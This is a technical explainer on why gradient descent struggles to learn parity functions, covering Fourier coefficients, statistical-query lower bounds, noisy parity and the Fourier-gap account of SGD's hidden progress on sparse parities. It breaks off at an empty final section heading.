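# How gradient signal decides what neural networks learn: sparse parities, staircase functions and hidden progress

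## Parities, gradients and the question of which solution training reaches

A neural network is a function with a large number of adjustable weights, and training means changing those weights until the outputs match a set of labelled examples. Nearly all training uses some version of stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which repeatedly takes a small random batch of examples, computes the direction in weight space that lowers the error fastest, and steps a short way in that direction. SGD works well on many practical problems, but it fails to learn some very simple rules that a modest network can compute exactly, or learns them only after a long stretch with no visible improvement. Theorists study this difference between what a network can compute and what SGD learns by using artificial targets on strings of bits, where they can often work out the gradient by hand, and the standard hard case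 is parity.

### Parities

Take inputs of n bits, where each bit is +1 or −1 and all strings are equally likely. Choose a set S of positions. The parity over S, written χ_S, is the product of the bits in those positions:

χ_S(x) = ∏_{i∈S} x_i

A parity function on k of n input bits, each +1 or −1, equals +1 when an even number of those k bits are −1, and −1 otherwise. Edelman, Goel and colleagues (2023), in *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, compare it to a light bulb controlled by k out of n switches. Flipping any of those k switches turns the bulb on or off, and the other switches have no effect. If k is much smaller than n, the function is a k-sparse parity. In the k-sparse parity problem, a learner has to work out which k bits matter from random inputs and their labels.

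With two relevant bits, parity is the familiar XOR function (write +1 for 0 and −1 for 1). It has four inputs:

| x₁ | x₂ | label x₁x₂ |
|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | +1 |
| +1 | −1 | −1 |
| −1 | +1 | −1 |
| −1 | −1 | +1 |

Suppose a learner looks only at x₁. For either value of x₁, the label is +1 in one row and −1 in the other. So x₁ alone doesn't help predict the label, and by symmetry neither does x₂, although the two together determine it. XOR has served as a simple example of a hard problem for neural networks since Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert wrote about it in 1969.

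Parities are also the building blocks of every other function on ±1 bits. Any such function f is a weighted sum of parities, and there is only one choice of weights that works:

f(x) = Σ_S f̂(S) χ_S(x), where f̂(S) is the average of f(x)·χ_S(x) over all inputs

This is the Fourier expansion of f, and the numbers f̂(S) are its Fourier coefficients. The sum runs over all 2ⁿ sets of positions, including the empty set, whose parity is the constant 1. O'Donnell and Tan (2012), in *Analysis of Boolean Functions*, give the majority vote of three bits as an example:

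MAJ(x) = ½x₁ + ½x₂ + ½x₃ − ½x₁x₂x₃

When two ±1 functions have an average product of c, they agree on a fraction (1 + c)/2 of inputs. The coefficient ½ on x₁ therefore means that guessing x₁ predicts the majority vote correctly on 75% of inputs. Each relevant bit of a majority vote can thus be detected from its own correlation with the vote. The expansion of a parity, by contrast, has only one term, the parity itself, with coefficient 1.

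They are zero because distinct parities are uncorrelated. In the product of χ_S and χ_T, a bit that belongs to both sets appears squared, and it drops out because the square of ±1 is 1. The product is therefore the parity over the bits that belong to exactly one of the two sets. If S and T differ, there is at least one such bit, and flipping it flips the sign of the product. Half of all inputs therefore give +1 and half give −1, so the average is zero.

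### Networks, losses and gradients

Most of the theory concerns two-layer networks, which have the form

f(x) = Σ_j u_j σ(w_j·x + b_j), with j running from 1 to r

Each of the r hidden units takes a weighted sum of the input bits, adds a constant b_j, and applies a fixed nonlinear function σ. The output layer takes a weighted sum of the results, with weights u_j. The number r is the width of the network. A common choice for σ is the ReLU, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. The network classifies an input by the sign of f(x).

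A loss function measures how far the output is from the correct label y on one example. The square loss, for instance, is ½(f(x) − y)². Averaging the loss over the whole data distribution gives the population loss, and the gradient of that average is the population gradient. For the square loss, its component for any single weight θ is

average of f(x)·∂f/∂θ − average of y·∂f/∂θ

The first average depends only on the network and the inputs. The second also depends on the target, because it is the correlation between the label and the sensitivity of the output to θ, viewed as a function of the input. If the target is the parity χ_S, the second average is by definition the Fourier coefficient of that sensitivity function at S. Whether gradient descent can detect a hidden parity therefore depends on the size of these Fourier coefficients.

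Nobody computes the population gradient by averaging over all inputs, since 50 bits already allow about 10¹⁵ of them. SGD estimates it from a minibatch of B random examples and updates every weight by

θ ← θ − η × (gradient averaged over the minibatch)

where η is the learning rate. The estimate is correct on average, but it is noisy, and the noise shrinks only as 1/√B. Edelman and colleagues put the requirement at about 1/τ² examples, up to logarithmic factors, for an error of at most τ in every component. Seeing an effect of size 0.01 thus takes on the order of 10,000 examples, and an effect of size 0.0001 takes 100 million. A signal can be present in the population gradient and still be far too small for any affordable batch.

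The source of the batches also matters. Training on fresh data, also called online training, draws new examples at every step. In the parity experiments of *Learning with Shallow Neural Networks on Cluster-Structured Features* (2026), for example, each step used 64 newly generated samples, so a run of 10,000 steps at that batch size would use 640,000. The alternative is to collect m examples once and reuse them at every step. Abbe, Kamath and colleagues analyse both regimes in *On the Power of Differentiable Learning versus PAC and SQ Learning* (2021) and count the examples separately for each. Training for T steps on fresh batches of size B uses TB examples, whereas T steps of full gradient descent on a fixed set use m examples, however large T is.

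On fresh data, every minibatch gradient is an unbiased estimate of the population gradient at the current weights, and memorising old examples does not help with new ones. If training instead reuses a fixed set of m examples, the weights soon depend on those particular examples. Training then follows the gradient of the average loss on that set, and a network can drive this loss to zero while its accuracy on new inputs (its test accuracy) stays at chance.

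### Representing, identifying and finding a parity

A network can fail to learn a target because it cannot represent the target, because the data do not determine it, or because training does not find it. For parity, the first two causes are easy to rule out.

Take representation first. The parity of k bits depends only on their sum. For k = 3 the sum t can be −3, −1, 1 or 3, and the parity in these four cases is −1, +1, −1, +1. Let s(z) be a threshold unit, with output +1 when z ≥ 0 and −1 otherwise. Then

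χ_S(x) = s(t + 2) − s(t) + s(t − 2)

which is a two-layer network with three hidden units. The same alternating construction works for every k, and *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* (2026) uses it to show that k + 1 threshold units are enough. ReLU networks do about as well. Shalev-Shwartz, Shamir and Shammah (2017), in *Failures of Gradient-Based Deep Learning*, prove that a single hidden layer of slightly more than 3n/2 ReLU units can represent any parity on n bits, by giving each even count of relevant 1s a trio of units that responds to that count alone.

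Identifying the set S takes few examples. For n = 50 and k = 3, there are 50·49·48/6 = 19,600 possible sets, and log₂ 19,600 is a little over 14. Each label carries at most one bit of information, so in principle roughly 14 labels are enough, and random examples come close to this. Because distinct parities are uncorrelated, each wrong candidate disagrees with the true labels on exactly half of all inputs, so every new example eliminates about half of the remaining wrong candidates. After 20 examples, the expected number of wrong candidates left is 19,599/2²⁰, or about 0.02. The number of examples needed also grows slowly with n and k. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, there are about 2.6 × 10²³ candidates, but 78 bits are enough to specify one.

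The remaining problem is finding the relevant bits. Barak, Edelman and colleagues (2022), in *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning*, stress that a learner who tests guesses by their correlation with the label gets no feedback from a near miss. If the relevant bits are 1, 2 and 3, the guess {1, 2, 4} has two of them right, but its average product with the label is zero, so it predicts with 50% accuracy. The guess {17, 31, 46} has none of them right and scores the same, as does every other wrong guess among the 19,600 candidates. A computer can try that many candidates, but it cannot try 10²³.

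This obstacle is specific to the learning method. If the labels contain no errors, each example gives a linear equation modulo 2 about which bits belong to S, and Gaussian elimination, the standard method for solving linear systems, recovers S in polynomial time. Because it combines individual examples exactly, it fails once even a small fraction of the labels are wrong. Gradient descent with ordinary numerical precision instead uses averages over many examples, which contain very little information about a parity.

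Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues observed this effect when they trained a ReLU network on the parity of a random subset of about half the input bits. The network had width 10n, more than six times what their own construction needs. Accuracy after a fixed number of steps fell as n grew, and at around n = 30 the network did no better than guessing in any reasonable time. Sparse parities are easier to learn, and Barak and colleagues successfully trained a variety of ordinary networks on the n = 50, k = 3 problem. The lack of feedback between whole guesses therefore cannot fully explain how hard parities are to learn. A network does not have to test one complete parity at a time, and its gradient may contain a weak signal from individual relevant bits. The lower bounds for gradient methods address how weak that signal must be.

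More generally, a network that can represent a function may not learn it through training. Abbe and colleagues point out that polynomial-size networks can represent every function that a computer can evaluate in polynomial time. If gradient descent always found the weights with the lowest training error, it would learn all of those functions efficiently, which is impossible under mild cryptographic assumptions.

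### Several solutions, one training run

Training on a fixed data set can also have the opposite problem, that too many solutions fit. After ten examples of the n = 50, k = 3 problem, about 19 wrong triples still agree with every label. A wide network can also represent functions outside this list of triples, including ones that match the m training labels and behave arbitrarily on the other inputs. The argument that 20 examples suffice assumed a list of 19,600 candidates, so it does not apply to such a network. Abbe and colleagues observe that heavily overparametrised models typically have many weight settings with zero training error, most of which generalise very badly. Networks trained in practice still often generalise well, and low training error cannot explain this because the bad solutions have it too.

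One proposed explanation rests on solution volume. The solution volume of a behaviour is the probability that randomly drawn initial weights, without any training, produce a network with that behaviour. This equals the share of parameter space that such networks occupy, with each region weighted by its probability under the initial distribution.

According to the volume account, training reaches one solution that fits the data rather than another because it occupies more volume in parameter space. In Scherlis and Belrose's version (*Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, 2025), the architecture makes simple functions abundant in parameter space, and the optimiser only has to lower the loss while sampling the low-loss region without much bias. *Zero Generalization Error Theorem for Random Interpolators via Algebraic Geometry* (2025) goes further and calls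 it increasingly evident that SGD behaves like uniform sampling from the solutions that fit.

The rival answer is that gradients lead training to one solution and not the other. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) describes the general form of this idea, an implicit bias of SGD, as the prevailing view. For parity-like targets, the idea is that SGD moves towards whatever the gradient reveals at the current weights. It can therefore reach a rare solution if a series of detectable steps leads there, and may fail to reach a common one if no such series exists.

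The two answers can agree, since a behaviour that fills much of parameter space also lies close to many starting points. An experimenter can distinguish them by keeping the architecture, the initial weight distribution and the training set fixed and changing only the path, for instance through the batch size or the order of the examples. These changes do not alter any solution's volume, so the mix of solutions across many runs would stay the same if volume alone decided the outcome, but could shift if gradients did. Scherlis and Belrose themselves consider the volume-only claim too strong for real networks.

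## Why gradients say almost nothing about most parities

For a weight θ, let g(x) = ∂f/∂θ be the sensitivity of the network's output to θ at the current weights. As the previous section showed, the square-loss gradient for θ depends on the hidden set S only through the Fourier coefficient ĝ(S). There is one such coefficient per weight, and a short calculation shows that these coefficients are tiny for most sets S.

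### A fixed total shared among all parities

Expand g in parities, square it, and average over all inputs. The cross terms vanish because distinct parities are uncorrelated, and the square of every parity is 1, so

Σ_T ĝ(T)² = average of g(x)²

where T runs over all sets of positions. This is Parseval's identity. Call the right-hand side A. It doesn't depend on the target. If S is one of M equally likely candidates, the squared coefficients at those M candidates add up to at most A, and therefore

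average over candidates S of ĝ(S)² ≤ A/M

The typical size of the signal is thus at most √(A/M), where √A is the typical size of the sensitivity. By the same identity, at most 1/τ² parities can have a coefficient of size τ√A or more, so no more than 10,000 can reach 1% of √A. One weight's sensitivity may be strongly correlated with a few parities, such as x₁ alone, but not with many.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove the same bound for the whole gradient at once. They draw the target at random from M mutually uncorrelated functions. The variance of the gradient over this draw, meaning its average squared distance from the mean gradient, is at most G²/M, where G² is the average squared length of the vector of sensitivities. The theorem also covers losses of the form r(y·f(x)) in which r changes no faster than its argument, a family that includes the usual classification losses. Since the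 label is ±1, the derivative of such a loss is the sum of a part that is the same for both labels and a part multiplied by the label. Only the second part depends on the target, and the calculation above applies to it.

The argument doesn't depend on the architecture. A wider or deeper network changes A and G, but a typical candidate's share is still at most 1/M. This bound also doesn't depend on how many weight settings would compute the parity exactly.

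### Signal and sampling noise

SGD estimates ĝ(S) by averaging y·g(x) over B examples. The variance of that estimate is (A − ĝ(S)²)/B, which is very close to A/B when the signal is small. The squared signal is therefore on average at most about B/M times the squared noise. For a typical weight, the batch has to contain around M examples before the signal is as large as the noise. Many small batches can replace one large batch, provided the weights hardly move across those batches.

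The two cases below show how much M matters. The first is the problem from the previous section, with three relevant bits among 50. In the second, S can be any subset of 100 bit positions.

| | 3 bits among 50 | any parity on 100 bits |
|---|---|---|
| candidates M | 19,600 | 2¹⁰⁰ ≈ 1.3 × 10³⁰ |
| largest typical signal, as a share of √A | 1/140, or 0.7% | 2⁻⁵⁰, or about 10⁻¹⁵ |
| noise with B = 64, as a share of √A | 12.5% | 12.5% |
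| examples needed for signal to match noise | about 20,000 | about 10³⁰ |

In the first case, 19,600 examples fill about 306 batches of 64, which takes a few seconds of training, and SGD does learn sparse parities of this size. In the second case, a computer that processed a billion examples per second would need about 4 × 10¹³ years, or some 3,000 times the age of the universe. Even an exact population gradient wouldn't help much, because standard 32-bit arithmetic resolves relative differences of about 10⁻⁷, and rounding would usually erase a signal of 10⁻¹⁵.

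Both columns show averages over candidates. Most of the 2¹⁰⁰ parities involve around 50 bits, so they dominate the second average. A parity on one or two bits can be one of the few with a large coefficient.

### From one gradient to a whole training run

The bound covers only a single setting of the weights. Training visits thousands, and tiny differences between targets might in principle build up along the way, so the variance theorem alone doesn't prove that training fails. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove a result about whole runs only by also assuming that each gradient contains an arbitrary error much smaller than machine precision.

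Abbe and Sandon (2020), in *Poly-time universality and limitations of deep learning*, replace the arbitrary error with random noise. They add a little Gaussian noise, with standard deviation σ, to every weight update, and then compare training on the real target with training on junk labels, meaning labels drawn by coin flips that have nothing to do with the input. At the first step the two expected gradients differ by a tiny vector. If that vector is small next to σ, the noise blurs the two runs into almost the same distribution of weights. The second step then begins from almost the same distribution, and the argument repeats. The differences can at most add up from step to step, which leads to the bound

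accuracy ≤ ½ + (J/σ)·(1/B + 1/M)^¼

Here J is the junk flow, the total length of the gradient steps in the run on junk labels. The theorem also covers other classes of targets, with 1/M replaced by the cross-predictability, the average squared correlation between two functions drawn independently from the class. Two random parities from a list of M have correlation 1 if they are the same and 0 otherwise, so the cross-predictability of the list is 1/M.

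For parities on n bits, they prove a sharper result for full gradient descent. When n is large enough, no network of polynomial size whose initial weights don't depend on S can be trained to an accuracy of ½ + 2^(−n/10) on a random parity. This holds for up to 2^(n/10) steps, with a learning rate and derivatives of up to 2^(n/10) and noise of variance as small as 2^(−n/10).

This proof depends on the noise, because without it a designer could choose initial weights that make imperceptible early differences grow until they matter. The noise is added to the weight updates, not to the labels, and it can be exponentially small. Abbe and Sandon point out that the same amount of noise in the labels would not disrupt Gaussian elimination.

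### Statistical queries

Theorists knew the general form of this barrier long before anyone applied it to deep networks. In 1993 Michael Kearns introduced the statistical query (SQ) model, in which the learner submits functions φ(x, y) with values between −1 and 1 instead of seeing examples. For each function, it receives a number within a tolerance τ of the average of φ over the data, which can be the least helpful number in that range. Gradient components are averages of this kind once scaled to lie between −1 and 1, so T steps on a network with p weights amount to Tp queries.

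The lower bound for parities follows from the same identity. Because y is ±1, every query splits as

φ(x, y) = a(x) + y·b(x)

where a is half the sum of φ(x, +1) and φ(x, −1), and b is half their difference. The true answer is the average of a, which doesn't depend on the target, plus the Fourier coefficient of b at S. Now suppose the learner receives the average of a every time. This is a valid answer for every S whose coefficient is no larger than τ, and by Parseval's identity at most 1/τ² parities have a larger one. Each query therefore rules out at most 1/τ² candidates, and a learner needs about M·τ² queries to single out S.

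With 2¹⁰⁰ candidates and a tolerance of one in a million, an SQ learner needs more than 10¹⁸ queries. For k-sparse parities, M is roughly nᵏ/k!, so at a fixed tolerance the number of queries grows at least as fast as n raised to some fixed multiple of k, written n^Ω(k). Barak and colleagues compare this with the roughly k·log n examples that determine S. For n = 1,000 and k = 10, fewer than 100 examples are enough in principle, while an SQ learner with a tolerance of 0.01 needs about 10¹⁹ queries.

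When k stays fixed as n grows, nᵏ is polynomial in n. Abbe and Sandon accordingly find that full gradient descent with polynomial resources can learn random parities of k bits if k stays bounded, but not if k grows with n. The lower bound of about nᵏ queries is also nearly tight. *Matching the Statistical Query Lower Bound for k-Sparse Parity Problems* (Kou, Gu and colleagues, 2024) proves that a two-layer network trained with sign SGD solves the problem with n^(k−1) examples, up to logarithmic factors. Sign SGD moves each weight by a fixed amount in the direction set by the sign of its gradient, and here it ignores gradients below a threshold. Each example contributes to the gradient estimates for all n incoming weights of a hidden unit, so n^(k−1) examples correspond to about nᵏ queries.

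### Learners that use individual examples

The barrier applies to averages. Gaussian elimination avoids it by working with individual examples. Write the bits as 0 and 1, and let sᵢ be 1 if position i belongs to S and 0 otherwise. Each label is then the sum, modulo 2, of the sᵢ at the positions where the input has a 1. Suppose n = 3 and the examples are 110 with label 1, 011 with label 1, and 111 with label 0. They give

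s₁ + s₂ = 1, s₂ + s₃ = 1, s₁ + s₂ + s₃ = 0 (modulo 2)

Adding the first equation to the third gives s₃ = 1. The second then gives s₂ = 0 and the first gives s₁ = 1, so S consists of positions 1 and 3. With n unknowns, n + 10 random examples determine S with probability above 99.9%. Solving m equations in n unknowns takes on the order of mn² operations, as *Computationally Efficient Replicable Learning of Parities and Applications* (2026) notes. For 100 bits that is about a million operations, compared with the 10³⁰ examples in the table above. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats parity as the standard example of this difference between learners that use raw examples and those that use only averages.

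SGD can also train on batches of a single example. For B = 1, the accuracy bound above is empty because the term 1/B equals 1. Abbe and Sandon show that a better proof would not fix this. They construct polynomial-size networks that can carry out any polynomial-time learning algorithm when SGD trains them on one example at a time, with the weights serving as memory. One such network learns parities, even though its initial weights contain no information about S. The construction still works with some noise in the updates, but it needs more than one hidden layer.

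Abbe and colleagues extend this to larger batches and show that the result depends on numerical precision. Let ρ be the rounding error of the gradient. If ρ is below 1/(8B), SGD on a suitable network can imitate any learner that works from examples. If B is much larger than log(n)/ρ², SGD can do no more than an SQ learner. Imitation is possible partly because the fraction of a batch with a given property is a multiple of 1/B, so rounding an answer with an error below 1/(2B) gives the exact count. Their procedure uses exact counts to recover a complete example. It starts with an empty prefix and counts how many examples in a fresh batch begin with it. If several do, it lengthens the prefix by one bit, choosing 0 or 1 in proportion to the counts. Once exactly one example matches, further counts from the same batch give that example's remaining bits. Recovering one example takes on the order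 of n queries.

For B = 64 the threshold 1/(8B) is about 0.002, and 32-bit arithmetic is far more precise than that, so the SQ lower bound does not formally apply to ordinary training. But ordinary training does not use the specially built network. There is no reason to expect random initial weights to contain a mechanism for extracting and storing examples, and experiments give no sign of one. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, trained standard multilayer networks for 10,000 steps on parities over half of the input bits, and found that learning became harder as the inputs grew longer.

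Abbe and Sandon close part of this gap with a theoretical result about SGD on single examples, with a little Gaussian noise added to the initial weights and to each update. They assume that the first three derivatives of the loss stay bounded near the training path, so small changes in the weights have limited effects. Under this assumption, accuracy on parities falls towards chance as the learning rate γ shrinks and the number of steps grows as 1/γ. When γ is small, the noise required is smaller than the updates themselves. Abbe and Sandon also conjecture that, even without added noise, a randomly initialised network will fail on every target whose average squared correlation with random networks is negligible. If true, the conjecture would extend the barrier to ordinary SGD, but nobody has proved it.

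### Noisy parity

Wrong labels create a second obstacle, which seems to affect every algorithm. In the noisy parity problem, also known as learning parity with noise, each label is flipped independently with a fixed probability below one half. Gaussian elimination adds examples together, which also combines their errors. If 5% of the labels are wrong, an equation that combines 50 examples is correct with probability ½ + ½·0.9⁵⁰, or about 50.3%, which is barely better than chance.

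The best-known improvement is a 2003 algorithm by Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman, which combines far fewer examples at a time and runs in time on the order of 2^(n/log n). *From Approximation to Emergence* (July 2026) still describes this as far from polynomial. *Learning Latent Algebraic Structure from Ambiguous Set Observations* (August 2026) uses the hardness of noisy parity as a standard assumption to prove that another learning problem is hard.

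*Near Optimal Algorithms for Noisy k-XOR under Low-Degree Heuristic* (2026) observes that sparsity helps, but it seems to help only to a limited extent. Trying every set of k positions takes about nᵏ steps. According to *Constructive Approximation under Carleman's Condition, with Applications to Smoothed Analysis* (2025), the fastest known algorithm needs n^(ck) steps for a constant c below 1, and researchers conjecture that no algorithm can reduce the exponent to a vanishing fraction of k. Barak and colleagues trace this conjecture to a 2003 paper by Michael Alekhnovich and list several cryptographic schemes that rely on it.

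This matters for neural networks because SGD usually tolerates some wrong labels. An ordinary network that learned k-sparse parities much faster than n^Ω(k), even with a few per cent of the labels flipped, would refute the conjecture, however it used individual examples. A network specially built to imitate Gaussian elimination doesn't refute it, because it also fails when some labels are wrong.

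The hardness of noisy parity is still an assumption, however, and a related assumption is now in more doubt. Lattice-based encryption relies on the hardness of a similar problem, in which the noisy equations hold modulo a number larger than 2. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reported on 30 November that the AI company Anthropic had found an attack on this encryption, and that three independent researchers had confirmed it. The attack is theoretical and poses no immediate risk, and the news was about lattices, not noisy parity, but it is a reason to be somewhat less confident in conjectures of this kind. The SQ lower bound is unaffected because its proof doesn't rely on any unproved assumption.

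### A single fixed parity

All the lower bounds for gradients so far average over S or take the worst S. No fixed function is hard for every learner, because some learner simply outputs that function. For any particular S, for example, someone could set a network's initial weights to compute χ_S, and it would need no training. It makes more sense to ask whether a fixed parity is hard for a standard network whose initial weights were chosen without regard to S.

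Symmetry explains why gradients carry almost no information about most parities. If the initial weights are drawn independently from one distribution, relabelling the input bits does not change the network's average behavior. A parity on any 50 of 100 bits is then as hard to learn as any other parity of that size, and there are about 10²⁹ of them. This argument does not apply to the full parity, which multiplies all n bits together, because there is only one set of size n. In practice, however, the full parity is no easier than smaller ones for standard networks to learn with gradient methods.

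Shoshani and Shamir (2025), in *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks*, prove a bound for any single parity, including the parity of all input bits. They study networks with one hidden layer of ReLU units and Gaussian initial weights, trained by gradient descent on the population loss with Gaussian noise added at every step. The loss is minus the average of f(x)·χ_S(x), so it is 0 for a network that always outputs 0 and −1 for one that computes the parity. With high probability, the loss stays within exp(−|S|/18) of 0 unless the number of steps or some other quantity, such as the width, is exponentially large in |S|, the number of relevant bits.

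The central step concerns one hidden unit that switches on when w·x > 0. Its gradient depends on the Fourier coefficient at S of that on–off function. Shoshani and Shamir prove that for Gaussian w the average squared coefficient is below 6·exp(−|S|/4). This average equals the average, over two independent inputs x and x′, of the product of their parities and the probability that a random w switches the unit on for both. That probability depends only on x·x′, so it can be expanded in powers of x·x′. A power lower than |S| has no term containing every relevant bit, so its average product with the two parities is zero. The remaining powers contribute an exponentially small amount.

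The gradient is useful if w has equal weights on the bits of S and zeros elsewhere, because the coefficient then shrinks only as a power of |S|. Such weights are very rare under the Gaussian distribution. Elsewhere the gradient is so weak that the added noise dominates, and the weights move almost like a random walk, which is very unlikely to reach the useful region in a reasonable number of steps. The objection is correct that training would work from a good enough start, but a standard random start almost never provides one.

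The theorem has narrow conditions. For the square loss, Shoshani and Shamir's proof covers only a single ReLU unit, because with more units the weight distribution loses the symmetry that the proof needs. They leave SGD open for a similar reason, since its sampling noise depends on the current weights. Architecture also matters. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues mention that a suitable recurrent network, which reads the bits in sequence, can learn the full parity. Shoshani and Shamir cite a two-layer network with a bump-shaped activation and integer initial weights that learns to predict parities slightly better than chance. They still conjecture that parities are hard for gradient methods on an extremely broad class of architectures.

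The constants are also loose. With 100 hidden units, 2,000 input bits, noise of standard deviation 1 and 1,000 steps, the theorem applies only to parities of about 1,500 bits or more, whereas in experiments training already stalls on inputs of around 30 bits. The theorem gives no information about three relevant bits among 50, because its conditions fail and exp(−3/18) is 0.85 in any case. A sparse parity may therefore still leave a gradient signal large enough for SGD to use.

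## How SGD finds a sparse parity while the loss stays flat

Barak and colleagues trained 15 network configurations on fresh data to test how widely SGD succeeds on sparse parities, and then worked out where in the gradient the usable signal lies. Six configurations were two-layer networks with 10, 100 or 1,000 hidden units and either a ReLU or a zᵏ activation. Eight had a single hidden unit with an oscillating activation, such as a sine. A single such unit can compute a parity because the parity alternates between +1 and −1 as the sum of the relevant bits grows. The last, the PolyNet, multiplies k weighted sums of the input together.

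The experiments covered every combination of n = 10, 20 or 30, k = 2, 3 or 4, eleven batch sizes from 1 to 1,024, three distributions of initial weights and three losses. In every combination, at least 5 of 25 trials reached 100% accuracy on 8,192 test inputs within 100,000 steps, for at least one of four learning rates. That is only a fifth of trials, but nearly all succeeded when batches were large enough. Networks with only k hidden units were less reliable and needed batches of at least 16. Transformers, the architecture behind language models, also needed batches of at least 16, as well as a different optimiser.

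On these small problems the number of steps grew roughly as n^(αk), with a small constant α that depended on the architecture. The exponent is proportional to k, as in the SQ lower bound. In almost all configurations accuracy stayed near 50% for most of the run and then rose quickly to 100%. The exceptions were wide networks with the activation zᵏ, whose error fell steadily from the start, so the target alone does not make a plateau inevitable. The error of these networks fell faster with more units and larger batches.

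### Evidence against random search

SGD succeeds suddenly after a long stretch of flat loss. Barak and colleagues give several reasons to reject the explanation that noise in SGD moves the weights at random until they happen to land on a solution.

The distribution of finishing times is evidence that SGD does not find the parity by random search. A random search has no memory, so its chance of success is the same at every step. About 0.7% of runs would then finish within the first hundredth of the median time, or roughly 7,000 runs in a million. A million trials of SGD included many unusually slow runs but no successes near the start.

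The variation between runs is also evidence against SGD finding the solution by luck. Runs that started from the same initial weights but used different batches had very similar loss curves, while runs with different initial weights finished at very different times. If SGD found the solution through random noise from the batches, changing the batches should have mattered more than changing the initial weights.

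The way training time depends on k is also evidence against blind search. A blind search through the weights should take time exponential in n, because nothing in a standard network or its initial weights favours functions of only a few bits. A search through all sets of k bits would take about nᵏ steps, but nothing in a ReLU network restricts the search to sets of that size. Such a search would also follow the same power law at every n, whereas SGD's exponent increases with n.

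Finally, Barak and colleagues varied the network's width from 1 unit to 3 million, for k = 3 and n = 30, 40 and 50, with 1,000 runs per setting. Finishing times levelled off at large widths. If each hidden unit searched independently, a network with a thousand times as many units should finish about a thousand times sooner. Extra units mainly made very slow runs rarer.

### The Fourier gap

The alternative explanation is that the gradient contains a small but consistent signal about individual relevant bits. A single ReLU unit is enough to derive it. Let n be odd, set all n weights to 1, and use the correlation loss −y·f(x), which is low when output and label agree in sign. The slope of the ReLU is 1 for positive inputs and 0 for negative ones. Let h(x) be 1 if most of the bits are +1, and 0 otherwise. The population gradient for the weight wᵢ is then

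−(average of y·xᵢ·h(x))

The label y is the product of the k relevant bits. If bit i is relevant, xᵢ appears twice in y·xᵢ and cancels, leaving the parity of the other k − 1 relevant bits. If bit i is irrelevant, y·xᵢ is a parity of k + 1 bits. The gradient is therefore minus a Fourier coefficient of h, at a set of size k − 1 for a relevant weight and k + 1 for an irrelevant one. A majority function has larger coefficients on smaller sets, so the relevant weights receive larger gradients.

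Suppose n = 5, k = 2 and the relevant bits are 1 and 2. Of the 32 inputs, only the 16 with a majority of +1s contribute. For w₁, the product y·x₁ is x₂, which is +1 in 11 of these 16 inputs and −1 in the other 5, so the average over all 32 inputs is (11 − 5)/32 = 0.1875. For w₃, the product y·x₃ is x₁x₂x₃, which is +1 in 7 of the 16 and −1 in 9, so the average is −2/32 = −0.0625.

| weights | y·xᵢ | +1 and −1 cases among the 16 | gradient |
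|---|---|---|---|
| w₁, w₂ (relevant) | the other relevant bit | 11 and 5 | −0.1875 |
| w₃, w₄, w₅ (irrelevant) | x₁x₂xᵢ | 7 and 9 | +0.0625 |

SGD steps against the gradient, so with a learning rate of 1, the first step raises the two relevant weights to 1.1875 and lowers the other three to 0.9375. A single ReLU unit cannot compute the parity of two bits, but its first gradient already shows which two bits are relevant.

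SGD can find the relevant bits individually, even though a wrong guess at the whole set gives no feedback about how close it is. The function h is weakly correlated with a great many parities at once, and each weight's gradient depends on h's correlation with a parity that differs from the label's by exactly one bit.

Barak and colleagues define the Fourier gap γ as how much larger the coefficients for relevant bits are than those for irrelevant bits, in absolute value. Here it is 0.125. For larger even k, the formula for the majority function implies that the relevant gradients are (n − k)/(k − 1) times as large as the irrelevant ones, and the gap is of order n^(−(k−1)/2). The gap could hardly be larger, by Parseval's identity. Because h is symmetric in the bits, it has the same coefficient at every set of k − 1 bits. There are about n^(k−1)/(k−1)! such sets, and their squared coefficients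 add up to at most ½, the average of h².

The gap γ determines how many examples are enough to identify the relevant coordinates. Once the error in every gradient component is below γ/2, the k largest components are exactly the relevant ones. That takes on the order of (log n)/γ² examples, which scales as n^(k−1) log n. For n = 51 and k = 2, the gap is 0.055 and 1/γ² is about 330. For k = 4, the gap shrinks to 0.0011 and 1/γ² rises to about 870,000.

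The majority function has no correlation with parities of an even number of bits, so both kinds of coefficient are zero when k is odd. Adding a bias term shifts the threshold away from zero, which breaks the symmetry and restores the signal. Barak and colleagues report that some of their set-ups fail for odd k without biases.

Wrong labels only weaken the signal. If each label is wrong with probability p, every average that depends on the target is multiplied by 1 − 2p. When 49% of labels are wrong, this factor is 0.02, so estimating the signal with the same relative precision takes 2,500 times as many examples. ReLU networks with 100 units still learned the parity for n = 50 and k = 3 at that noise level, although training took much longer. Gaussian elimination fails with far fewer wrong labels, so the networks cannot have been using a similar method.

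### When extra width helps

The Fourier gap also suggests why making a network very wide helps so little. If each initial weight is ±1, the signs of the weights affect only the signs of a unit's gradient coefficients. Every unit then has the same gap, and a thousand units mostly repeat the same measurement on the same examples.

Later experiments found larger benefits from width. In *Progressive distillation induces an implicit curriculum*, Panigrahi, Liu and colleagues (2024) found that wider networks learn sparse parities in fewer steps, as Edelman and colleagues had a year earlier. In Transformers, adding attention heads, which combine information from different positions, helped more than widening other parts. Panigrahi and colleagues describe the extra units or heads as parallel search queries, which sounds closer to the explanation that the million-trial experiment had ruled out.

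The two findings are compatible if different units read different bits. *Representation Complexity Along Learning Trajectories* analyses units that each read a pool of s input bits. A smaller pool gives a larger signal, of order s^(−(k−1)/2), but a unit receives the signal for a relevant bit only if its pool contains the other k − 1 relevant bits. Take n = 100 and k = 3. Units that read all 100 bits have a signal of order 1/100 and need around 10,000 examples. Units that read 10 bits have a signal of order 1/10 and need around 100 examples, but covering every pair of bits takes on the order of 100 different pools, times a logarithmic factor. In both cases, width times the number of examples is near n^(k−1).

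That result concerns carefully chosen pools and a learner that reads off the answer from one round of gradients, so it does not predict how much faster an ordinary wide network will train. It shows that extra units help to the extent that they differ from one another. Barak and colleagues counted only the units in their width experiment, so they could not separate the effect of these differences from the effect of size.

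### From a first gradient to a trained network

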